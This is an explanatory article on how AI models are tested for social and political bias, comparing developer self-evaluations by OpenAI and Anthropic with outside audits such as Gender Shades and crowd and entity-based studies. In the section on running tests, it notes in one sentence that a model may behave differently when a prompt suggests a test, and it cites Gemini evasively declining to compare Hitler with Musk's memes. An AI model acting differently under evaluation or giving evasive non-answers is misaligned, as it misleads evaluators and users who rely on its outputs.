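# Who Should Test AI Models for Bias, and What Makes the Results Credible

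## What a bias evaluation is and who can run one

A bias evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model treats groups of people, or political viewpoints, unequally. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in reply to a written request (a prompt). Employers and public offices also build these models into their own software to sort applications or draft letters. The companies that make the models test them for bias, as do academics, journalists, auditing firms and governments, and results for the same model often differ. Much of the difference comes from how each evaluator built the test and what they could see, pay for and publish.

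### Social bias and political bias

Social bias is unequal treatment or stereotyped portrayal of people based on traits such as sex, race or age. Suppose a hospital manager asks a chatbot for reference letters for two nurses with the same record, Emily and Michael. The chatbot emphasizes kindness in Emily's letter and leadership in Michael's. If this happens every time the manager tries it, the names are probably the cause.

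*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the research, defines bias as different treatment of social groups, or different results for them, caused by long-standing imbalances of power between them. The survey calls the term subjective and normative, with reason, since not every difference is unfair. A pregnant woman who asks which painkillers are safe should get a different answer than her husband would. Someone has to decide which differences count as bias before anyone can measure it.

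Political bias is unequal treatment of political viewpoints, parties or candidates. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic's account of testing its own models, gives the example of a user who asks for a defence of each of two opposing positions and gets three detailed paragraphs for one and bullet points for the other. Every sentence in both answers may be true. Anthropic also acknowledges in the post that political bias has no agreed definition. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for a single side. The evaluator must then decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is itself a political question.

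### From a definition to a published score

Government bodies have begun to set out how to run an evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency about a draft guide, divides the work into three stages: set objectives and select tests, run them, then analyse and report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives outside evaluators a more detailed sequence. It mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out tests of how a model is inclined to behave, which include most bias evaluations, but the same order of steps applies to them.

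An evaluator who wants to know whether a company's language model favours one group of job applicants begins by defining the bias. "Recommends women less often than equally qualified men" is specific enough to check by counting, while "unfair to women" is too vague to test. The Network asks evaluators to fix the definition in advance, state what it leaves out, and measure separate components separately. OpenAI's political test has this form. It scores five things: language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, language that amplifies it, political opinions that the model presents as its own, one-sided coverage, and refusals without a valid reason. Later steps cannot repair the damage that a careless definition does to a test's validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures.

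The evaluator next needs prompts, and can write new ones or use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines benchmarks by their use, which is to make results comparable across models and over time. A known weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions may end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score better on them than on new questions.

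Many bias tests use paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in the group or political side they name. Our evaluator could submit each application twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Anthropic wrote 1,350 political pairs on 150 topics. OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Evaluators disagree about which kind of test to use, and the choice can change the result.

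The evaluator must also fix the model's version and settings, because the name alone does not identify what was tested. One setting, the temperature, controls how random the choice of words is. Another controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic found that the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation, can substantially change Claude's responses to political questions. Programs that query a model through the API, the developer interface, often omit the consumer app's system prompt, so a test through the API and a test through the app may in effect cover two different products. The Network also warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

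Then the evaluator sends the prompts and records the answers. A single run is not enough, because the same prompt can produce different answers, even at a temperature of zero. Evaluators usually run a small pilot to catch faults, then run several trials per prompt and log every input and output. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and repeating the trials does not solve this problem.

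Answers like "recommend" or "reject" are easy to grade, but an essay needs a grader, a person or AI model that scores it, usually against written criteria. AI graders make it practical to score thousands of answers, but they can be biased themselves, so the Network tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. OpenAI and Anthropic each used one of their own models as the main grader, and Anthropic also ran a check with an OpenAI model.

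### A worked fairness gap

The single grades still have to become a figure. Suppose the screening model recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 equally qualified applicants from group B. The fairness gap is the difference between the average outcomes of the two groups:

60/100 − 45/100 = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

Statisticians call this the demographic parity gap. A gap of zero would mean that the model recommends both groups at the same rate. The same counts also give a ratio, 45/60 = 0.75, so "0.15" in one document and "0.75" in another may describe the same result.

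The formula doesn't account for whether applicants are equally qualified. If group A's applicants had more experience, a gap of 15 points could arise without any bias in the model. Evaluators can ensure equal qualifications by swapping only the names on identical applications. If they use real applicants, they have to show that the groups' qualifications match.

Chance also produces gaps. For two separate random samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 0.07, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 29 points. The interval just excludes zero, but the true size of the gap remains very uncertain. If each group had 20 applicants, with 12 recommended in one and 9 in the other, the gap would still be 15 points, but the interval would run from about −16 to 46, which is compatible with no bias.

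An average can also hide bias. A model that favoured group A by 15 points for engineering jobs and group B by 15 points for nursing jobs would show no overall gap if each job had the same number of applicants from each group.

The last step is publication. Developers usually report results in a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests and known risks at release. The Network asks evaluators to report the uncertainty of their results and to record the model version, provider, prompt templates and scoring settings, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without these details. It also counts preregistration as best practice. Evaluators agree on the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model, which makes it harder to run many tests and publish only the most flattering result.

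### Who runs the test

In a first-party evaluation, the model's own developer runs the test and reports the results. In a contracted audit, which auditors also call second-party, the tested company chooses and pays an outside firm to run the test. In a third-party evaluation, the tester is an outsider whom the tested company neither chooses nor pays, such as a university group, a newspaper or a civil-rights organisation. In government testing, a regulator, a public buyer or a state testing institute runs the test.

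The literature does not use these labels consistently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserve "third-party" for evaluators with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls hired auditors "external" and counts regulators, journalists and non-profits as third parties. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) classes bias audits for public procurement as "second-party" because the buyer is a party to the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies "third-party" to auditors whom the audited company may well be paying. Readers therefore can't tell from a press release announcing a third-party audit who chose the auditor or who paid.

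It is more useful to ask who controls the model, the test, the money and the publication. The typical arrangement looks like this, though individual contracts and laws vary:

| Type of evaluation | Model | Test | Money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party evaluation | Developer has full access, including to unreleased versions | Developer designs or selects it | Developer's own budget | Developer decides |
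| Contracted audit | Auditor sees what the contract allows | Company and auditor agree on the scope | Tested company pays | Contract decides, often with a say for the company |
| Third-party evaluation | Evaluator uses the public app, the API or downloadable weights | Evaluator designs or selects it | Grants, donations or a newsroom budget | Evaluator decides, at some legal risk |
| Government testing | Access depends on legal powers or the developer's consent | Agency designs or selects it | Public funds | Agency decides, within the law and any agreement with the developer |

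Developers are in the best position to test the model itself, because they can do so before anyone else sees it and can fix what they find. However, *Independent Evaluations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that companies often keep internal evaluations private and that self-evaluators may be more forgiving than external ones. An outside firm can get some of the same access through a contract, but Brundage and colleagues observe that when an assessment draws on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication.

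By contrast, a newspaper or university group chooses its own test and publication date, but it can test only what the developer offers to the public, and the law may not protect it. Speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) called for explicit legal protection for outsiders who test models for bias and other harms, similar to what some software-security researchers already have.

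Governments can in principle compel access. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024), bodies such as the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission and the Netherlands Court of Audit can audit certain algorithms, but have done so sparingly. A state tester may also have only API access. In the glossary of its ARIA testing programme, NIST (2025) describes the systems under test as ones to which it has API access. Official status therefore does not guarantee access to a system's internals. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the testing arrangements as well as of the evaluator: who defines the harms and the scoring, who supplies the computing power and the model, and whether the evaluator can publish, repeat and continue the work.

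### What the evaluator can see

Black-box access means that an evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough for the hiring test above, which needs only applications and recommendations. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the model's internal values or its weights, the numbers learned in training. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also include the ability to train the model further and see what changes. They use "grey-box" for partial views of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. They use a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the developer built the model, such as the training data and internal test results.

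Definitions of white-box access also vary. The glossary of Brundage and colleagues includes training data, so readers cannot tell from the phrase "white-box audit" alone whether the auditors saw the data. When a developer releases a model's weights for download, anyone with enough computing power can examine the model's internals. People disagree about how much a bias audit gains from more than black-box access.

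### Four questions about any result

Whoever ran the test, the credibility of a published result turns on four questions.

- **Did the test measure the right thing?** A gap in recommendations measures unequal treatment in screening. It contains no information about whether the same model writes stereotyped rejection letters, and a developer who cites it as proof of a "fair" model has stretched it.
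- **Did the evaluator test the right model?** If the employer runs the model with its own instructions and the evaluator tested the public chatbot, the 15 points may not apply to a single real applicant. The same goes for a result from March if the developer replaced the model in April.
- **Was the evaluator free to report?** An auditor who needs the client's permission to publish may have found a gap of 15 points that nobody outside will ever read about. The published audits then give too favourable a picture, even if each of them is accurate.
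- **Can someone else check it?** Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures a system's properties, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. To verify the hiring result, a checker would need the 200 applications, the exact prompt, the model version and settings, and the 200 answers. With only the published gap, the checker has to take the evaluator's word for it.

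## The case for developers testing their own models

A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company sees it. If the model writes letters that praise Emily's kindness and Michael's leadership, engineers can retrain it, run the test again and release a version with a smaller difference. An outsider usually finds the same fault after release, when managers have already sent some of the letters. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it runs its political evaluations before every launch. One of its 2026 system cards also has sections on election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public test of social stereotypes.

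The developer can also fix the bias it finds. Anthropic has described two ways to do this with Claude. It can rewrite the system prompt, which requires no retraining, and it uses what it calls character training, which rewards Claude during training for answers that match a written list of traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic says that the system prompt is not foolproof and that character training is experimental, but a newspaper that finds a slant in Claude cannot use either method.

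Bias is easier to fix when you know its cause. If a model describes nurses called Emily as kind, the cause may be thousands of old reference letters in its training data, and only the developer can search that data and change the mix. Reuel and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of developers, accept that only developers can report with authority on where training data came from.

Developers can also study real conversations, which outsiders lack. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51 per cent were specifically about elections or voting. Only about one in 10,000 contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on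 Election Day the share touching on politics, policy or social issues rose to about 10 per cent, and the share about elections or voting to more than 5 per cent. It also reports that users wanted help with the decision itself far more often in obscure contests, such as votes on judges or ballot measures. An academic who writes test questions about presidential candidates has no way of learning this. A slanted answer probably matters most in obscure contests, because the voter has few other sources of information.

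Finally, a company has reasons to want accurate results, at least in private. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies run these evaluations to make an informed decision about how much risk to accept. A test that understates the risk is useless for that purpose.

### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT

The political bias test that OpenAI published on 9 October 2025 draws on most of these advantages. OpenAI took 100 topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes, such as those over parenting and gender roles. The test has about 500 questions, five on each topic: one charged liberal, one mildly liberal, one neutral, one mildly conservative and one charged conservative. In the charged liberal question on the southern border, the user complains of racist militarization while children die seeking asylum. In the charged conservative question, the user describes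 an invasion and asks why the military isn't being used to stop it. The neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. OpenAI accepts that a model may match the user's tone, but wants its facts, reasoning and coverage of viewpoints to stay the same whatever the question's slant.

The grader was GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It checked for five kinds of fault, which OpenAI calls axes: user invalidation (for example, putting the user's phrase in scare quotes), user escalation (amplifying the user's slant), personal political expression, asymmetric coverage and political refusals.

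The grader scored each axis and then gave the whole answer a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to each question to show what it means by objectivity, and used them to check the grader's scores.

Among the older models, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, since a score of 0.1 does not mean that one answer in ten was biased, and even OpenAI's reference answers scored above zero. The comparison between old and new models is more informative because they all answered the same questions under the same grading rules.

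OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The usual faults were one-sided coverage, escalation and opinions that the model presented as its own. Refusals and dismissive language were rare. Charged liberal questions reduced the answers' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that last result, which is awkward for the company, but the cause is uncertain. The five questions on a topic differ in content as well as in slant, so they are not paired prompts. In the set on family life, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, while the charged liberal one accuses conservatives of stripping women of basic rights. The models may have done worse on the liberal questions because they lean left, or because OpenAI happened to write harsher liberal questions.

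OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all responses show any sign of political bias. No outsider could have produced this figure, and using real traffic addresses a weakness of bias tests, which often ask questions that few users ask. However, "all responses" includes recipes and computer code. Suppose that 5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses touch on politics, which is close to the share of US conversations that Anthropic found for Claude. Then 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 0.2 per cent of the political ones, or one in 500. If only 0.5 per cent of responses were political, up to 2 per cent of them could show bias, or one in 50. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. It does not state how many responses it sampled or what score counted as a sign of bias.

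The test is also narrow. OpenAI began with US English, though it says early results suggest the same five axes apply elsewhere, and it left out answers that depend on web search. An outsider would struggle to repeat the work because the post includes only ten of the questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, without the detailed rules for each axis.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

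Anthropic published its test five weeks later, on 13 November 2025. The company had reported some assessment of political bias for each of its models since February of that year, but the earlier version relied on manual work. Automation let the company use thousands of prompts.

This test uses paired prompts, such as one request about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. The variety is useful because a model that explains both parties' tax plans fairly might still joke about only one party.

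Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers. The other two are whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses to help. Anthropic's main results were as follows:

| Model | Settings in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Lowest thinking setting, no system prompt | 97% |
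| Grok 4 (xAI) | Thinking on, own system prompt | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | Extended thinking off, Claude app's system prompt | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Extended thinking off, Claude app's system prompt | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Low reasoning setting, no system prompt | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Own system prompt | 66% |

If the score is the share of pairs that passed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 80 of the 1,350 pairs and Gemini about 40. Anthropic considers the top four models similar.

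On the other measures, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 per cent of its answers, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 35 per cent, Grok 4 with 34 and Llama 4 with 31. Opus 4.1 refused 5 per cent of requests, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 per cent, Llama 4 refused 9 per cent and Grok 4 refused almost none. A model can therefore rank high on one measure and lower on another in the same test.

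Anthropic released the full set of prompts and the grader's instructions, so anyone can rerun the test with other settings or another grader. Eleven days after first publishing the post, it also publicly corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing views from 28 to 35 per cent. The original figure would have put the model behind Grok 4 and Llama 4.

### What the rivals' higher scores prove

Two competitors' models outscored Claude on a test that Anthropic had designed, run and graded with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Claude beat ChatGPT but slightly lagged Grok and Gemini. A company that rigged the ranking would probably have put its own model first. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 gave broadly similar scores when it regraded a sample of 250 prompts, although its scores for Llama 4 differed noticeably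 from Claude's.

However, a developer's self-interest can affect a test long before the grading. Anthropic trains Claude to meet a particular definition of even-handedness, then measures even-handedness by much the same definition. Another company might decide that its chatbot should write no partisan essays for anyone. That model would treat both sides equally but would probably score badly on Anthropic's test, which grades whether both requests get helpful answers. A company can reasonably test a model against its own goals, but the score then shows how well the company met those goals, which a reader may not share.

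A second reason for caution is that Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 without a system prompt. Anthropic included system prompts where they were publicly available, but this difference may still account for some of the five- or six-point gap between the two models. However, Gemini came first without a system prompt, so a model can score well without one.

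Anthropic also chose when to publish. According to Fortune (2025), the company drew attention to its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". A respectable score was useful to Anthropic then, even one three points below Gemini's. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have published a score as low as Llama 4's. Anthropic reports on political bias with each model, which makes selective publication less likely but doesn't rule it out.

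The rivals' higher scores are therefore good evidence that Anthropic reported its results honestly, but much weaker evidence that it picked the right test. Anthropic cautions that very different measures of political bias might give quite different results, and some outside tests do disagree with these scores. Anthropic also lists limits that apply to every model in the table: the topics come mainly from current US politics, each topic counts equally however much voters care about it, and the test grades one answer to one short prompt, so it would miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

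### The scores in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported results of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about the same as their predecessors' five months earlier. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5.

A larger jump followed in Anthropic's midterms post of 14 October, which reported even-handedness scores of 99 per cent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that also tried a small test of its own, looked through five Anthropic pages and did not find the number of pairs, the grader or a confidence interval for the 99 per cent.

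The rise from 95 to 99 per cent means that the share of failed pairs fell from one in 20 to one in 100. Claude may have improved that much, but Anthropic had put the questions online eleven months earlier, so the new models may have seen them in training. A change of grader could also have shifted the score. Three models in different size classes all scored 99 per cent, so the test has little room left to tell them apart, and Anthropic will need harder questions to measure further progress.

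By contrast, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, contains no new score. It refers readers to the 2025 evaluation and calls OpenAI a leader in the field. That evaluation covered GPT-5 and older models, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 models by the time it updated the page. The page also says that ChatGPT searches the web for election topics and breaking news and shows live vote counts from the Associated Press. The 2025 evaluation excluded web search, so its scores do not cover some of the answers that voters were most likely to see.

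### What developers leave out of their reports

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests are unusually well documented. The main evidence against relying on developers is that most of their reports contain far less. Reuel and colleagues, in the version of their study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 186 reports that developers had issued with new models. They compared these with 248 sources from after release, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, and scored each report on each subject for detail:

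- **0:** no evaluation.
- **1:** a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- **2:** a concrete result with little explanation, such as a percentage on a named benchmark.
- **3:** enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put it in context.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64, and third parties gave more detail on all seven subjects. The reports released with the models seem to have been even less detailed. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models gives about 0.56, so the 0.77 average probably includes material that developers published later.

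For bias, the reporting got worse and then recovered sharply at the end:

| Quarter | Models released | Average detail on bias (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 18 | 0.94 |
| 2024, second | 15 | 0.87 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 |
| 2024, fourth | 19 | 0.42 |
| 2025, first | 14 | 0.57 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 |

The last figure is the highest since early 2023, but it is based on only 11 models. An average of 1.09 is 12 points in total, which four thorough reports could produce. The data also stop just before OpenAI and Anthropic published their political tests, so it is unclear whether the recovery lasted.

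Reuel and colleagues followed individual developers from one release to the next and found the same decline, so it does not come only from new and careless companies entering the market. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed similar trends. Developers still differ a great deal. Among the 16 with published averages, Google had the highest average score for reporting on bias, at 2.0, compared with 1.47 for OpenAI, 1.22 for Anthropic and 0.27 for the French company Mistral.

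A defender of the developers can fairly object that the scale used in the comparison with third parties measures how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A useless test described at length would get a higher score (3) than a careful test that the company kept to itself (0). Anthropic's November 2025 post would probably get a 3, and a bare "99 per cent" would get a 2, even if the two reported results were equally accurate.

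The other objection is that the difference between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates how much more outsiders do, because of how the researchers found their sources. For developers, they collected official releases, whether or not the accompanying documents contained anything on bias. For outside evaluations, they searched for phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" a given subject, kept the peer-reviewed papers, and added leaderboards and some papers that team members had suggested. A paper about evaluating bias will nearly always describe its evaluation in detail. If outsiders had thoroughly tested 50 of the 186 models and ignored the other 136, the third-party average would still be close to 3. Outsiders do concentrate on popular models, mainly American and then Chinese ones, so a developer's own report may be the only source on a lesser-known model.

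Neither objection explains the decline over time, because both the earlier and later reports came from developers. The best source on the reasons for the decline is ten interviews that Reuel and colleagues held in September 2025 with people at for-profit and non-profit developers. One person at a for-profit company said that bias gets reasonable attention but is "not a priority right now", and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, directly affect business figures, or meet a legal requirement. Another interviewee said that companies worry less about bias than about toxic output, which they already treat as a risk to their reputation. Others pointed to practical obstacles, such as too few researchers and a lack of good tests. Ten anonymous people, few of them from outside Europe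 and North America, cannot represent the whole industry, but remarks like the first person's are more believable because they reflect poorly on the speaker's own employer.

The interviews also weaken the argument that developers should test their own models because they have information outsiders lack. Only developers know the conditions under which people labelled their data and moderated their content, and only about 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned those conditions. A developer may use what it knows to fix a model before release without giving the public any evidence to judge the model by.

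The bias that Reuel and colleagues scored is mostly social bias, such as stereotypes and discriminatory output. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic presented in detail are about political bias, which the US government was complaining about at the time. This fits the claim that developers test, or at least publish, what someone is pressing them on. Their reports still cover social bias. Anthropic's 2026 system card has about two pages on political bias and about two on the stereotype benchmark.

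## The case for outside researchers and journalists

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, compares AI companies that test their own models for bias to students who grade their own exams. In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay for his newsletter Free Systems, he calls OpenAI's and Anthropic's political tests serious and thoughtful. But he doubts that a model can reliably detect a slant it picked up in training, or that the public will trust a company's rating of its own product.

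Outsiders such as university researchers have no product to defend and no reason to favour any company's model. They can ask questions that the developer did not think of or preferred not to ask. They can also judge every model by the same rule, whereas Anthropic's comparison of chatbots gave some models a system prompt and others none.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known outside audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and classified each face on a skin-type scale that dermatologists use. The programs were right about 88 to 94 per cent of the time overall, but their error rates were as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned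 women and no higher than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

The companies could easily have run this test themselves, since it needed only black-box access and a set of faces with enough darker-skinned women to measure accuracy for them separately. They either had not run it or had not published the result.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same photographs through the companies' newer versions in August 2018. They also added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

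| Company | In the first audit? | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | No data | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | No data | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did about as badly in 2018 as the other three companies had done a year earlier. This suggests that public criticism caused much of the other three's improvement, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The three companies named in the first audit also knew which faces a second test would probably use, and may have done better on those faces than on others. IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

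Even this audit was not done entirely by outsiders. The paper by Buolamwini and Gebru lists Gebru's employer as Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies tested. Microsoft had the lowest error rate of the three for darker-skinned women, but its rate of one in five was still unflattering.

Journalists do similar work. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race, and in 2017 that it was still letting housing advertisers do so. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, cite this reporting as an example of what repeated checks can achieve. More recently, the Washington Post tested whether popular chatbots give balanced answers on political controversies, according to Hindi (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

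### Questions that developers did not ask

Most audits of AI decisions look at high-profile settings such as hiring and criminal justice. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at everyday chores, which people increasingly hand to AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf). The researchers took activities from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days. For each activity, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. It then played 20 invented characters from each of several groups, which differed by race, gender identity or political ideology, and made a choice for each character. The researchers measured the fairness gap between the group that chose an option most often and the group that chose it least.

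Alexander and colleagues found 506 cases with a statistically significant gap, across all 17 of the survey's main categories. Only 25 per cent of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, while every character with another ideology did. All the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking preprinted ones. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking form, 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for White, Black and Asian characters. Each choice is trivial, but they warn that small differences may add up. A user whose agent always sends a text message instead of filing a form will have fewer records to support a refund request or complaint.

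The researchers were deliberately searching for such bias, so the figure of 506 does not show how common it is. They tested 804 combinations of an activity and a trait. If a scenario showed no significant gap, GPT-5.4 could rewrite it up to three times, and the researchers did not adjust their 5 per cent significance threshold for the extra attempts. With four attempts, even an unbiased model could produce a "significant" gap in up to 18.5 per cent of combinations (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 150 of the 804.

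Most of the 506 cases are probably not flukes, though. The researchers reran 306 of them on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices followed the same order in more than 90 per cent of cases on both models. But both models received the same character descriptions, so some of the agreement may come from how those descriptions were written. The audit also didn't test agents in real use, which may have to guess a user's race or politics from other information.

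The researchers then asked 500 US adults which of the 306 cases most needed a review. The participants made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases. When several people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Their combined choices still ranked 70 cases clearly high or low, compared with about 17 in random data. For race and gender, a larger gap did not make people more likely to choose a case. They were more concerned when all the characters in a group made the same choice, or when the stakes were high.

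Participants also overlooked some bias because it matched their own stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant complained that the AI made women look scared, while another thought the difference was realistic. Participants gave gender cases the lowest priority overall, even though some had extreme gaps. A company that used such a vote to decide what to fix would leave some common stereotypes in place.

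### One rule for every company

Outsiders can also compare companies. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked about 10,000 Americans which way the answers leaned. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. Their opinions of Elon Musk or Google therefore could not directly affect the ratings.

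On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw it in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Musk's xAI had the second-strongest, although it advertises its lack of bias. When the researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok was the most left-leaning of the major models, and only Google's Gemini did not lean noticeably left.

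The study's most persuasive finding is that Democrats also saw a slant in most companies' models, though a smaller one than Republicans saw. If only Republicans had seen a slant, their own politics could have explained it, but Democrats had less reason to complain about answers that favoured their side.

The study measures how answers look to readers, not whether they are accurate. Hall accepts that users may think a correct answer is slanted or an incorrect one neutral. He and his colleagues therefore concentrated on questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. One of Alibaba's models argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw that answer as left-leaning. On questions of fact, the same method could reward a model for being vague. Hall gives the example of Gemini, which in February 2024 would not say whether Hitler or Musk's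 memes had done more harm to society.

Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat often, but a test that needs no human readers can be much larger. For *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 models. They put different names into the same sentences and asked the models to classify each version. One sentence described how a country's funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for verification. The right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so a model whose answer changes with the name is relying on something other than the evidence.

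The total is the product of several numbers. The researchers used the names of roughly 2,400 politicians, countries and companies. They put each name in about 4,000 sentences, 1,000 for each of four tasks, and ran every sentence in three languages and with four versions of the instructions.

For each sentence, they turned the model's answer into a score that was higher when the model gave more probability to favourable labels. They then compared each name with all the others:

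bias score = (score with this name − average score for all names) / standard deviation across all names

Suppose a sentence has an average score of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If it scores 0.25 with Sweden in the blank, Sweden's bias score for that sentence is (0.25 − 0.20)/0.05 = 1. Each name's final score is the average over all its sentences and tasks.

Politicians from the centre to the left averaged 0.040, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Donald Trump had the lowest score of any politician, at −0.87, and Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, had the highest, at 0.55. Western countries averaged 0.277 and the Global South −0.053. Scores also varied by task. Israel averaged 0.149 on three of the tasks but −0.427 when the models had to detect breaches of international law. The models showed less bias in Chinese and Russian than in English,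 but in the same direction. China and Russia scored lower in their own languages.

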